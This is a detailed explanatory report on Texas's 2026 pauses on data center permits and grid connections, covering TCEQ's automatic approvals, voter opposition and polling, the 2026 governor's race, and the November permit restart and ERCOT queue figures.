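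Sam Law, the FracTracker researcher who wrote the report, was especially worried that people who had heard about the pause would stop watching for notices and miss their 30 days to request a hearing. Someone did request a hearing on the Nexus project on 13 October. Still, a pause that delayed only the final permit could leave opponents worse off than no pause, because they had less reason to watch for a deadline that was still running. In Texas Public Radio's *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged* (2026), Law said, "They should stop accepting applications from data center-related things", and stop reviewing the ones they had.

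### Construction permits approved automatically

The two groups had found 35 actions by TCEQ on data center projects since the letter. Seventeen were steps in a review, such as assigning an engineer or publishing a notice. The other 18 were approvals, mostly for stormwater on construction sites.

| TCEQ action after 21 September | Number found by 19 October | Status a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up an application or assigning an engineer | 14 | No announced change |
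| Approving stormwater coverage for construction | 11 | Suspended |
| Certifying a site's estimated emissions | 7 | Still listed as issued |
| Publishing a public notice | 3 | No announced change |

On 21 October, FracTracker added nine more actions and three that were still in progress. Public Citizen separately counted at least 16 permits that TCEQ had issued since the order.

The stormwater approvals went through because TCEQ's online filing system, STEERS, approves builders' notices automatically. TCEQ apparently left it running after Abbott's letter with no way to identify data centers. The system approved construction at Caldwell Valley Technology Park, at the developer Crusoe's campus in Abilene and at EdgeConneX's campus in Cedar Creek. On 13 October it approved a site between San Antonio and Seguin for Sitespan. Law told 404 Media that projects for OpenAI and Amazon cleared the system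 in the week that the groups published their findings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas has suspended 17 data center construction permits* (2026).

Kathryn Guerra, a former TCEQ employee who runs Public Citizen's campaign on the agency, says she warned TCEQ at a public meeting on 7 October that it was still approving permits. On 19 October, Vise said in an email that TCEQ had issued none related to data centers. The next day, Mahaleris said that no state agency had issued any. Also on 20 October, Public Citizen noticed that TCEQ had begun to suspend some of the permits whose existence both men had denied.

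On 21 October TCEQ acknowledged the suspensions and shut down STEERS, its online filing system. Applicants now had to submit physical paperwork so that staff could check whether each project was related to a data center. Businesses use STEERS for many kinds of air and water permits and to report on their operations, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Texas environmental agency shuts down online permit filing system* (2026). The shutdown therefore also inconvenienced companies unrelated to data centers.

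The agency suspended at least 17 approvals. Law estimated they covered 5.2 square miles, or about 3,300 acres, including a 700-acre site in Hudspeth County, in far West Texas. Tom's Hardware describes all 17 as stormwater permits, but Marfa Public Radio's *TCEQ closes online permitting system* (2026) reports that some were for wastewater.

Victoria Cann, another TCEQ spokesperson, said that stormwater permits do not authorize anyone to operate a data center. Guerra answered that they give a developer legal authority to start building one. Both are right, but Cann's point does not justify the earlier denials. Abbott had paused all permits related to data center projects, and TCEQ itself had said in September that the pause covered authorizations for construction. A builder needs stormwater coverage for any site where the work will disturb an acre or more, which must include nearly every large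 data center. The agency also treated the stormwater approvals as covered by the order when it suspended them.

TCEQ did not reverse everything. On 26 October Texas Public Radio found that all seven emissions certifications were still marked as issued. TCEQ had both received and approved the latest one, for a site in Bexar County, on 16 October. Several applications for gas plants or generators were still marked "expedited", including one that appeared to belong to a data center project in Borden County.

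### Whether builders stopped work

When TCEQ suspended the 17 approvals, Law said that all clearing, grading and excavation at those sites had to stop immediately. Within days, he said that some developers might have continued because they were so used to automatic approval, and he asked TCEQ to inspect the sites.

The Houston Chronicle later investigated the same question, and the Texas politics blog Off the Kuff quotes its findings. Reporters used TCEQ records and satellite images to review 14 data center projects and found that construction had progressed during the pause on at least six. Some developers were relying on permits that TCEQ had not suspended, and others were building without any active permit.

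The clearest example is a $10 billion campus in Hall County, in the Panhandle. TCEQ told the developers it had suspended their permit, and its records showed no other permits for the project, but they continued to build on the 450-acre site.

Reporters looking for violations would probably start with the projects most likely to have them, so six out of 14 is not a reliable estimate for the whole state. The pause did not necessarily stop work at the other eight, either. Some may have had no construction under way, and satellite images can easily miss small amounts of work.

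The operators told the Chronicle that they had complied with TCEQ's orders. Some said the agency had given them permission to continue even while its public records listed their permits as suspended. Satellite images can show whether construction continued but not what TCEQ told the owners, so they cannot settle the question. Either the agency allowed work that its own records suggested it had stopped, or companies kept building despite a suspension. In both cases, a neighbor who looked up the permit could not have told whether the construction next door was legal.

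Guerra called the pause "flimsy at best", which seems fair for construction. The order did not cover work under existing permits, TCEQ mistakenly allowed new work to start for a month, and at least some developers kept going after the agency corrected its error.

### What the pause did stop

The pause worked much better on air permits for gas plants. Cleanview, a company that tracks data centers and power projects, checks the state's air permit database every day. For almost two months, it did not see TCEQ issue any permits for gas plants meant to power data centers.

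Cleanview's account is probably right, though it may seem to conflict with Public Citizen's count. Texas Public Radio reported that the 16 permits included some for major air pollution, but the breakdown of the 35 actions that Public Citizen and FracTracker found contains no final permit for a gas plant. The air permitting steps in it are reviews, notices and emissions certifications. Cleanview's account also supports Mahaleris on the narrow point that TCEQ had not approved the big gas projects.

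The length of the delay depended on how close a developer was to getting a permit. The pause lasted 53 days, so a company that would have received its permit on 22 September lost less than eight weeks. One that was still in review may have lost nothing, because TCEQ's engineers kept working. In Shackelford County, for example, VoltaGrid wants to install 620 gas engines for a data center that will serve OpenAI. Before the pause, TCEQ had estimated that it would issue that permit on 15 December, which was a month after the pause ended.

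Law had predicted in October that TCEQ would get everything in place and then "rubber stamp everything" once it heard from the governor. He was at least partly right, since the agency approved 2.9 GW of on-site gas plants for data centers within days of the restart. That figure is the best available measure of how much capacity the pause held back, though some of those permits might not have been ready before November even without the pause.

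Even 2.9 GW is small compared with what developers already had permission to build. By Cleanview's figures, they held air permits for about 21 GW of on-site gas plants before TCEQ resumed permitting, and only about 3 GW was operating or under construction. The pause did not stop developers from using those permits. Nexus, for instance, already had a permit for about 490 MW of gas engines in Hubbard. It needs far more to supply the whole campus, but it could continue building while it waited for a second permit.

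Uncertainty may have hurt developers more than the delay itself. In September no one could tell them when TCEQ would start issuing permits again or how it would treat renewals, amendments and standard permits. Bracewell's lawyers advised companies to check whether the pause would make them miss contractual deadlines and whether their contracts excused them. Lenders and customers faced similar uncertainty, since a data center waiting for an air permit may have no power to sell. A developer that already had its permits could offer more certainty, so the pause probably favored the projects furthest along.

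The order most constrained developers that were building off the grid and were about to receive an air permit. It was the first of Abbott's orders that these companies could not avoid by generating their own power. But TCEQ could delay a plant only if the company waited for its permit, and SpaceX began installing turbines near Brownsville before it had one.

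## Public opposition to data centers and the November election

### What Texans objected to

Abbott ordered both pauses during an election campaign, when most Texas voters did not want a data center near them. In August 2026 the Texas Politics Project (2026) asked 1,200 registered voters whether they supported or opposed "the construction of a data center in your community". Fifty-seven percent opposed it, most of them strongly, and 30 percent supported it. The June results were almost the same.

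The pollsters also asked what effect "building more data centers" would have in 13 areas, including these:

| Area | Expect a negative effect | Expect a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Natural environment nearby | 61% | 17% |
| Reliability of the water supply | 57% | 18% |
| Local energy bills | 56% | 20% |
| Reliability of the electric grid | 56% | 23% |
| Quality of life nearby | 55% | 22% |
| The local economy where you live | 39% | 33% |
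| Local government tax revenue | 26% | 42% |
| Local employment | 24% | 49% |
| US competitiveness | 21% | 46% |

Voters mostly expected data centers to benefit the country and the tax base but harm people living nearby. They expected more local jobs, but slightly more voters thought the local economy would weaken than thought it would strengthen.

People who had a data center nearby, or expected one, made more specific complaints. Cheryl Shadden, a nurse practitioner who lives across from one in Granbury, southwest of Fort Worth, said the noise never stopped and that data centers were taking 2.5 million gallons of water a day from the Brazos River and Lake Granbury. Brian Crawford, whose land borders a planned site, said at a June event that he expected to lose his dark skies and quiet nights and that the two-lane farm roads would become dangerous, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram.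 Adrian Shelley, Public Citizen's Texas director, was most worried about huge rural sites with "enormous gas plants", Texas Public Radio reported.

Some evidence supports the fear that data centers raise power bills. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* describes a Cornell University study of four large American grids between 2020 and 2025. The researchers found that data centers had raised wholesale power prices, most on grids that were already stretched, and that poorer rural households bore a disproportionate share of the cost. The study did not focus on Texas, so it can't show how much data centers add to Texans' bills.

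Residents also resented having little say. Hinojosa and others objected to non-disclosure agreements, which developers can use to conceal how much water and energy a site will need. Counties that tried to stop projects risked a lawsuit. Hill County, south of Fort Worth, approved the state's first moratorium in May 2026 and rescinded it a month later, after a developer sued for $100 million, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Cities have more power over land use than counties do. In June, San Marcos became the first Texas city with a moratorium, and Denton has adopted one since the election.

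Opposition crossed party lines, though Republicans were divided. In the August poll, 75 percent of Democrats opposed a local data center, while Republicans supported one by 45 to 43 percent. *Texans’ Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI* (Henson, 2026) reported that in June, Republican men supported a local data center by 52 to 38 percent, while Republican women opposed one by 50 to 31 percent. Republicans as a group still expected more harm than good for water, the grid, energy bills and life nearby.

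Some Republican officials were just as critical. Sid Miller called for a moratorium in May, citing the largest data centers' use of power, water and land. *‘We are not a bunch of woke Marxist liberals here’* (Webb, 2026) quotes Shawn Nanny, a Republican county commissioner in West Texas, as calling data centers and a planned $33 billion expansion of power lines the "straws that broke the camel's back" for voters unhappy with Abbott.

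By late summer, many opponents did not live near a data center. Jim Henson of the Texas Politics Project said in CBS News' *New polling on data centers* that the issue had become a "lightning rod" for unease about AI and anger at large corporations. In the June poll, 49 percent of Texas voters expected AI to harm the economy and 29 percent expected it to help. New rules on noise or water might therefore do little to change some opponents' minds.

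### The case for data centers

Supporters argue that data centers bring money and work to the places that accept them. In August, President Trump said that a community that wants one can expect "a lot of money", according to FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott defends data center pause*. Dozens of construction workers made a similar case to the San Antonio city council when it was considering stricter rules. "When a project leaves San Antonio, the jobs leave with it," said one of them, Joshua Gonzalez. A data center and power plant under construction in Wilson County, southeast of the city, should bring 1,000 construction jobs. But most construction jobs end when the building is finished, and the tax exemption requires only 40 permanent ones.

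Larry Sittre, a Republican commissioner in Medina County, based his argument on land rights and public budgets. He would rather have data centers than more housing subdivisions, which strain the county and its schools. A data center can pay property tax without adding pupils, although local tax breaks reduce what it pays.

The companies that endorsed Abbott's standards in August also accepted that they should pay for the grid infrastructure they need. Several agreed to reuse their water, supply their own power and limit their effects on neighborhoods. The last two promises can conflict, because a company may supply its own power by building a gas plant near those neighborhoods.

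Supporters also argue that the United States needs data centers to compete in AI. Matthew Wilson, a political scientist at Southern Methodist University, thought Trump might be right about the economy and national security but said most voters clearly disagreed.

Voters' views depended partly on what they would get in return. *Texas Statewide Data Centers Polling Memo* (Brown, 2026) summarizes a poll of 800 likely Texas voters that the Republican firm Cygnal conducted from 29 to 31 July. Voters split 46 to 45 percent on having a data center nearby if it made commitments such as paying its own costs and protecting water. When Cygnal also mentioned jobs, school revenue and relief on bills, support rose to 55 percent and opposition fell to 34 percent.

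The memo, which promoted Abbott's plan, came out the day after he ordered the grid pause. Campaigns usually publish internal polls only when they like the results, according to Off the Kuff's *Even Greg Abbott’s pollster thinks the Governor’s race is close* (2026). An August poll of 1,167 likely voters for the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, was much less encouraging for the industry. In that poll, 54.7 percent supported a local ban, and 54.2 percent opposed new data centers even when the question included safeguards, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas voters split on top races, oppose data centers and Flock-style cameras*. Safeguards alone may not have been enough to win a majority in either poll.

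### Hinojosa's call for a moratorium

Hinojosa first called for a statewide moratorium on 23 July 2026, eleven days before Abbott ordered the grid pause. She asked Abbott to sign an emergency executive order that would last until the Legislature met. By then the Democratic candidates for lieutenant governor, comptroller and agriculture commissioner had already backed a moratorium, but James Talarico, the party's candidate for the US Senate, had not. The Texas Tribune reported that on 22 July he had proposed tighter regulation and giving towns the right to reject projects.

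She was worried about a rush for approval. Developers and Abbott's donors knew that the Legislature would probably tighten the rules in 2027, she said, so "everybody’s trying to get their project in under the wire", according to the San Antonio Current. Her proposals for the Legislature appear in the Gina Hinojosa campaign's *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026):

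- communities would help decide whether and how data centers are built
- companies could no longer use non-disclosure agreements
- companies would have to prove that households would not pay more for electricity or water
- the state would end subsidies for data centers
- a data center's water contract would become unenforceable if it threatened a community's supply
- operators would have to hire union labor

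Several of her proposals, including an end to the sales tax exemption, resembled those Abbott made in June. The main differences were the moratorium, the union requirement and the power she wanted to give communities.

After Abbott ordered the grid pause, Gina Hinojosa's campaign predicted on its *Data Centers* page, by 9 August, that he "will likely lift it on November 4th, right after the election". Abbott did end a pause soon after the election, as the campaign had predicted, but it was the permit pause, which he had not yet ordered when the prediction was made. He ended it ten days after the vote.

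The same page called a temporary moratorium "a scam", although her own proposal was temporary too. The end of Abbott's pauses depended on an audit his own agencies were running, while hers would have lasted until legislators could act.

On 22 October, the day after TCEQ shut down its online filing system, Hinojosa posted a video promising that, as governor, she would ban all data center approvals until the Legislature passed laws to protect Texans. Her post accused Abbott of still approving data centers despite his pause, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026). The moratorium she had wanted in July would have lasted only until the Legislature met, but the ban she promised in October could continue indefinitely if legislators deadlocked.

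### The result on 3 November

Hinojosa won by about seven points. With 94.3 percent of precincts reporting, she had 5,057,741 votes (52.8 percent) to Abbott's 4,379,950 (45.7 percent), according to preliminary figures in Texas Border Business' *Gina Hinojosa Defeats Greg Abbott to Become Texas’ First Latina Governor* (2026). Abbott conceded that night. He had won by 10.9 points in 2022, and his campaign had spent $180 million since 2025. No Democrat had won the office since Ann Richards in 1990.

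Abbott had led in the late polls, by 50 to 47 percent in Adams and Jones's *Texas 2026* (2026), which surveyed 2,000 likely voters from 21 to 25 October, and by 50 to 49 in YouGov's *Texas General Election 2026* (2026), which surveyed 2,141 likely voters a few days later. Those leads were within or close to sampling error, but the polls underestimated Hinojosa's margin by eight to ten points. They may also have mismeasured what the people who voted cared about.

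### Whether data centers decided the race

Data centers were at least as unpopular nationally as in Texas. In a Gallup poll published in May, seven in ten Americans opposed having one built in their area, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). Opposition in Texas was lower, at 57 percent in the Texas Politics Project's August poll and 52 percent in Univision's *This Is What Texas Voters Think Looking Ahead to 2026*. Undecided voters may explain part of the gap, since opposition in the August poll rises to about two-thirds when the 14 percent with no opinion are excluded.

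It is much harder to tell how many people voted on the issue. For the country as a whole, Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, reported an NBC News exit poll, and CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race* gave the results of a Reuters/Ipsos survey. For Texas, the Texas Politics Project's *Texas Statewide Survey* (2026) has the full August results. The answers varied enormously with the question:

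| Who answered | What the poll asked, in short | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 likely Texas voters, July | Are data centers a top voting issue? | 8% said yes | Brown |
| 1,200 registered Texas voters, August | What is the state's most important problem? | Energy or the grid 3%, utility rates 2%, water 2%; data centers were not listed | Texas Politics Project |
| Registered Texas voters | Are data centers a major concern for the state? | 35% said yes | Univision |
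| Registered voters, around the election | How important is it to limit data center construction? | 42% said very important or the most important issue | CNA |
| Midterm voters nationwide | How much did data centers matter in your vote for Congress? | 23% said crucial, 33% said a major factor | Nazzaro and Frazin |

People tend to call an issue important when a pollster names it. When Texans had to choose a single problem, 19 percent chose inflation, 15 percent political corruption and 10 percent the economy. Some of those answers probably reflect anger about data centers, since Hinojosa blamed the centers for higher bills and attacked Abbott for taking the industry's money. Her campaign's overlapping themes make it hard to isolate the effect of any one issue.

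The exit polls are the best evidence that the issue mattered nationally. In NBC's exit poll, 76 percent of voters opposed a new data center in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. American networks have often shared a single exit poll, so the two findings may not be independent. CBS News also reported that most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, but most Republicans who opposed them still voted Republican, which suggests that party loyalty usually mattered more than data centers.

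Opposition to data centers themselves was clearer in local ballot measures. Voters approved 40 of 41 measures to restrict data centers and related projects, a count from Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage. In Ohio, 11 municipalities banned data centers outright, and a ban in Edgewater, Florida, passed with 77 percent of the vote. These results show that many communities wanted limits, but such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, and people voting on a local ban did not have to choose between candidates or parties.

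Survey researchers argue in the Talking Points Memo article that the backlash helped Democrats. In their August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65 percent opposed a local data center. Opponents favored the Democratic candidate for the House by 48 to 25 percent. Opposition was still associated with Democratic support after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics, so the link is less likely to simply reflect Democrats' greater dislike of data centers. But the survey measured both attitudes at the same time, so some people may have turned against data centers because the candidates they already liked opposed them. It also covered races for Congress, not governor.

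The Texas evidence is weaker, and some of it fits poorly with the idea that Abbott lost the election because of data centers. The University of Houston's *Texas Votes 2026* (2026) found in October that 79 percent of likely Texas voters supported limits on the number of data centers, but also that Abbott led by 49 to 46 percent. In rural areas, where opposition was among the strongest, his lead grew from 55–31 in June to 61–23 in August. The August interviews began two days after he ordered the grid pause, which may have helped him there. Over the same period, he went from five points ahead to four behind in the suburbs, where 60 percent also opposed a local data center. Both shifts come from small subsamples, and the Texas Politics Project attributed the suburban one to prices and the economy as well as data centers.

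The issue's effect on a local race in Medina County was similarly unclear. Sittre said it hurt his campaign, but he still won by nearly 16 points. His Democratic opponent, Eli Arroyo, did not think it had affected the outcome in such a Republican area.

Abbott also had problems unrelated to data centers. In the YouGov poll, 54 percent of likely Texas voters disapproved of Trump and 49 percent called the economy poor. Only 39 percent of Texas Republicans said in August that they were extremely enthusiastic about voting, down from 52 percent four years earlier. Hinojosa campaigned mainly on education and household costs, according to FOX 4's *Texas governor's race 2026* (2026). AP's *Democrat Gina Hinojosa elected Texas’ first Latina governor* attributed her win to a gloomy national mood and Talarico's strong Senate campaign as well as her attacks on data centers.

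Talarico also won, though he had not endorsed a moratorium. In the survey by Adams and Jones, 99 percent of Hinojosa's supporters also backed Talarico, and 95 percent of Talarico's supporters backed Hinojosa. Democrats then won every statewide office and the Texas House. Voters seem to have chosen a party more than a data center policy, though most Democrats on the ballot had criticized the industry.

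To close Hinojosa's lead, Abbott would have needed about 339,000 of her voters, or 3.5 percent of everyone who voted. That is nearly half of the 8 percent who called data centers a top voting issue in July, and many of those were presumably Democrats who would never have supported him. Data centers alone therefore seem unlikely to have decided the race, unless the issue became much more important by November or drew many people who would not otherwise have voted.

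None of the pollsters asked voters who had stopped supporting Abbott why. The election result also can't show what voters thought of his pauses. Some may have blamed him for inviting the industry to Texas, and others for stopping projects that would have given them work.

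## The order to resume permits, and what it left frozen

### The notice of 13 November

On 5 November 2026, two days after Abbott lost the election, ERCOT updated the PUC on its community impact survey. Developers had answered for 93 percent of the 465 projects in the survey. ERCOT considered this enough for "a statistically meaningful analysis for the final report", according to KRWG's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a reprint of a Texas Tribune story. ERCOT planned to file that report on 10 December.

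On Friday 13 November, Abbott's office notified TCEQ that it could resume issuing permits, and by Monday TCEQ was issuing them. The first appears to have gone to SpaceX. TCEQ confirmed the restart on Tuesday evening in a statement its spokesman Ryan Vise emailed to FOX 7 Austin, and Reuters reported it on Wednesday.

This sequence explains why published dates for the end of the permit pause differ. Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026) uses Monday 16 November, when permits began to move. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) uses the day of TCEQ's statement.

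News reports also disagreed about who had told TCEQ to resume permits. Reuters, in a story that CNA carried, cited TCEQ spokesperson Laura Lopez as saying that the grid operator had notified the agency. KRWG and the National Law Review reported that the notice came from the governor's office.

The Houston Chronicle obtained the letter. According to its account, quoted by Off the Kuff, Abbott's staff told TCEQ's leaders that the agency should resume permitting because ERCOT had gathered enough information for its audit. Reuters may have shortened the story, since the news about the survey did come from ERCOT.

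The notice to TCEQ came from Abbott's staff, who decided ten days after the election that ERCOT had done enough. The pause therefore ended by their judgment, not automatically when the grid operator reached a set point in its work. Abbott had announced the pause in September with a public letter and a statement, but his staff ended it quietly, and TCEQ was already issuing permits when it confirmed that the pause was over.

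### Whether the audit was finished

The National Law Review reported that ERCOT was still working on its audit and that the full findings were not due until 10 December. FOX 7 Austin wrongly described the audit as complete in its report on the restart, although it added that ERCOT had not published any findings.

Abbott's September letter had set more than one condition for TCEQ and other agencies, and the restart met none of them in full:

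| What Abbott required in September | Position on 13 November |
|---|---|
| ERCOT completes its review | Not met. ERCOT had yet to file either of its two reports |
| Data centers complete the audits by ERCOT and the Texas Water Development Board | Not met for ERCOT's audit, unknown for the board's |
| The PUC, ERCOT and the board have the information they need (for agencies other than TCEQ) | Partly met. ERCOT had most of its survey answers |
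| After the review, TCEQ approves only audited data centers that follow Abbott's directives | Apparently dropped. TCEQ returned to its normal review |

The reason Abbott's staff gave in November is closest to the third condition, which did not apply to TCEQ. When Abbott announced the pause, he also said it would let the state "thoroughly audit all data centers", according to the Chronicle.

The November letter relied on the community impact survey, which is only half of the audit. ERCOT was also still checking whether projects were eligible for Batch Zero. In its August timetable, ERCOT had set aside October and November for follow-up questions and developers' corrections. On 17 November, ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* web page still listed verification as a step developers had to complete before getting a final classification.

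Abbott could have defended restarting permits without the eligibility check, because the check deals with land deeds, equipment orders and construction contracts, and TCEQ needs none of these to judge a gas plant's emissions. But he did not make that distinction in his September letter, and his staff do not seem to have made it in November.

The community impact survey is more relevant to TCEQ's work because it covers water, noise and on-site power. However, it left out other projects besides off-grid campuses. ERCOT apparently did not survey the 373 large projects it had excluded from Batch Zero, and data centers below 25 MW did not have to answer any questions, according to Texas Standard, a public radio news program. The permit pause had applied to all of these projects.

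The high response rate was also less useful to TCEQ than to ERCOT. Answers from 93 percent of projects are enough for a report on the whole industry, but TCEQ decides on one project at a time, and the overall rate does not help it with the 32 or so projects whose developers did not answer. Weber (2026) reported in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* that ERCOT would keep the answers confidential. Two months after Abbott argued that TCEQ needed information from the audit, the agency was issuing permits without having explained how it would use that information.

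There is no public sign that the Water Development Board had finished its part of the audit by 13 November, and the reasons TCEQ and Abbott's staff gave for the restart concern only ERCOT. The board could have finished without announcing it, but then Abbott's office would have had good reason to mention it.

Abbott's position still has some merit, because if he mainly wanted companies to answer the state's questions, he had largely succeeded. In the spring, only about 7 percent of companies had answered the PUC's survey, but by November developers had answered ERCOT's longer one for 93 percent of projects. The two surveys went to different groups, though, and developers waiting for a grid connection had more reason to cooperate.

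He also had a legal reason not to prolong the pause. State law requires TCEQ to grant a qualifying air permit within a reasonable time, and the delay would have become harder to justify once ERCOT had its answers. But another four weeks probably would not have made much difference in court, and Abbott's staff do not appear to have used this argument.

### How critics explained the timing

In response, Public Citizen called on TCEQ's commissioners to resign. Its campaigner Kathryn Guerra objected that TCEQ had started issuing permits without sharing ERCOT's results with communities or explaining how it would use them. She also accused the agency's leaders of acting "unilaterally", but the letter from Abbott's staff shows that the governor's office had told TCEQ to restart. Her other objections are better supported, because ERCOT had no final results to share.

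Sam Law of FracTracker Alliance said that Texans were "tired of this political theatre". He called for "a true moratorium".

The columnist David Blackmon also thought the pause was political, and wrote that Abbott had ordered it out of "political panic". He said he had predicted in September that it would end soon after the election whether Abbott won or lost. In August, Hinojosa's campaign had made a similar prediction about the grid pause. Blackmon was right about the timing, though no one can know what Abbott would have done if he had won.

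Blackmon's claim that the pause was motivated "entirely" by politics is harder to prove. Abbott gave a reason for the pause in his letters, and companies answered ERCOT's questions. But the way the pause ended supports Blackmon's claim. Abbott's staff lifted it before ERCOT had met the condition in Abbott's letter, even though ERCOT's report was only 27 days away.

By acting on 13 November instead of waiting until 10 December, Abbott gave TCEQ 67 days rather than 40 to issue permits before Hinojosa took office on 19 January. As an outgoing governor, he had no more votes to win by keeping the pause, and each week he kept it would have left developers less time to get permits before a likely moratorium. Neither point proves that he meant to help developers, but the audit alone does not explain why his staff acted when they did.

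KRWG reported that neither Abbott's office nor Hinojosa's media team immediately responded to a request for comment on 17 November. The staff letter therefore remains the main explanation from the governor's side.

The restart may also create political problems for the developers it helped. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen wrote that Abbott's "lame duck permitting push" would probably strengthen Democratic demands for Hinojosa to take a firm stand, according to CNA. They thought it made an early agreement between her and the industry less likely. Developers that received permits before January might not mind, but those still waiting could face a less flexible governor.

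### Where the figure of 1,800 projects came from

The restart did not free every stalled data center in Texas, though some news coverage suggested it had. The November letter went to TCEQ, which cannot connect anyone to the grid. Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* combined the two pauses, reporting that the state had stopped more than 1,800 projects in August and was now approving them again.

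The number was circulating long before the restart. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reported on 13 August that more than 1,800 projects were seeking grid connections, but gave no source. The National Law Review describes the figure as a count of requests in ERCOT's queue. Those requests are not permits or approved projects, and about a tenth are not for data centers.

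The figure also looks too high for large projects. Pablo Vegas's *ERCOT Update* (2026), slides for a Texas Senate committee, divides the large loads seeking a connection on 28 July into five groups that add up to 688 projects. ERCOT's sorting in September covered 735 projects. Both totals include projects that ERCOT had excluded from Batch Zero.

ERCOT is unlikely to have left another thousand large projects out of those counts. The 735 projects average about 675 MW each, so together they already exceed the 474 GW that the whole queue was supposed to contain. If 1,800 projects shared that 474 GW, they would average only about 260 MW.

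One possible explanation is that someone counted the phases of large projects separately. Core Scientific's site in Pecos, for example, has 300 MW of existing load and another 300 MW that ERCOT will study in Batch Zero, according to The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Gets Conditional ERCOT Status for 1 GW at Texas Sites*, so it could count as one project or two. Another is confusion with ERCOT's separate queue for power plants and batteries, which had 1,949 active requests at the end of June. Neither explanation is confirmed, so ERCOT's own counts are safer to use.

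The 474 GW figure has a clearer origin. Vegas gave it as the total for June 2026, and Abbott repeated it in his August letter. But it is not a measure of what the grid pause stopped, because the queue total includes data centers that are already running. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* published a breakdown of the queue in April, when it stood at 445.8 GW:

| Stage in April 2026 | Power requested |
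|---|---|
| Developer had not submitted any studies to ERCOT | 321 GW |
| ERCOT was reviewing the studies | 93.7 GW |
| Project had met ERCOT's planning requirements | 22 GW |
| ERCOT had approved the project to energize, but it was not yet running | 3.2 GW |
| Already drawing power | 5.9 GW |

Almost three-quarters of the power in the queue belonged to projects at the first stage, and just over 1 percent was in use. Kern reported that in June Thomas Gleeson, the PUC's chairman, predicted that much of this demand would never reach Texas.

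Estimates from the property industry are also far lower. The real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield counts about 3.4 GW of data centers operating in Texas, 4.7 GW under construction and nearly 29 GW planned, according to *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, an article from the energy policy group Life:Powered. That comes to about 37 GW, less than a twelfth of ERCOT's queue. ERCOT also counts cryptocurrency mines and factories, but those account for only a small part of the gap.

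### How ERCOT sorted the queue in September

ERCOT's provisional classifications for Batch Zero give a better idea of which projects are serious. The National Law Review published the September results, which can be compared with the preliminary figures that Vegas gave in July:

| Class | 28 July, preliminary | September, provisional |
|---|---|---|
| Base load | 150 projects, 65 GW | 204 projects, 66.4 GW |
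| Base or studied load, undecided | 49 projects, 25 GW | None listed |
| Studied load | 127 projects, 114 GW | 158 projects, 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 362 projects, 294 GW | 373 projects, 302.2 GW |
| Total | 688 projects, 498 GW | 735 projects, 496.5 GW |

The September total is 22.5 GW higher than the 474 GW in most news reports, probably because the lower figure dates from June. The total had reached 498 GW by 28 July, close to the September figure. News reports kept using the June number because it was in Abbott's letter. ERCOT has not published a reconciliation, so a difference in how it counted projects could also explain some of the gap.

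The totals also depend on when ERCOT counted. Weber gives 191.8 GW for the 362 projects ERCOT included in September, while the base and studied loads in the table add up to 194.3 GW for the same number of projects. Weber's article came with a warning that the numbers would change.

Most of the power in the queue was therefore outside Batch Zero. In July, ERCOT had excluded 315 projects because they had no qualifying study and another 47 because their developers missed the deadline to submit a technical model. ERCOT's rules, not Abbott's order, kept these projects from connecting. They must wait for a later batch even if the grid pause ends.

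The studied loads also have a long wait because ERCOT has not finished the joint study. Even the projects that passed the first sorting would together need more than twice the grid's record demand, so some will probably receive less power than they asked for or have to wait for new transmission lines.

None of the classifications is final. According to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026), a project could still be removed if it fails the eligibility check, if its developer doesn't fix its technical model, or if it missed an entry requirement and the PUC doesn't excuse it. Developers can dispute a decision by ERCOT to exclude their project or move it from base load to studied load.

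ERCOT received 41 requests for exceptions in July. It planned to consider 11, most of them about the deadline for posting financial security, and rejected 21 because the projects did not have a qualifying study. ERCOT said it would take any exceptions to the PUC by December, so the list of projects could change again before the end of the year.

The number of projects the grid pause could delay in the near term is much smaller than any of these totals. The 17 projects that lacked only permission to energize total 6.6 GW. Six other large loads, totaling about 2 GW, were due to follow in the first three months of 2027. Up to 17 more, totaling 6.9 GW, had target dates in the three months after that.

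Together, these total at most 40 projects and about 15.4 GW. The later ones would lose time only if the pause lasted into 2027. The pause also delayed the joint study, which affects the rest of Batch Zero, but most of those projects could not have connected for some time anyway.

The projects released by the permit restart overlap only partly with those in ERCOT's queue. The restart helped developers that needed an air permit or approval to start construction, whether or not they wanted a grid connection. In the first week, TCEQ approved about 5 GW of on-site gas plants for data centers, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*.

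### Why the grid pause continued

The survey answers ended the permit pause but did not meet ERCOT's condition for ending the grid pause. ERCOT told the PUC in August that it would not approve large data centers to energize until it had finished the eligibility check for Batch Zero, and it was still working on that check in November.

As of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause. The National Law Review reported that no ERCOT notice lifting it had appeared in public records or news coverage, and that the PUC's docket reportedly contained no order to lift it. ERCOT had announced the delay to Batch Zero in a public notice on the day of Abbott's letter, so it would probably announce a restart the same way. After TCEQ resumed its work, the research firm Rystad Energy also described the grid pause as still in force.

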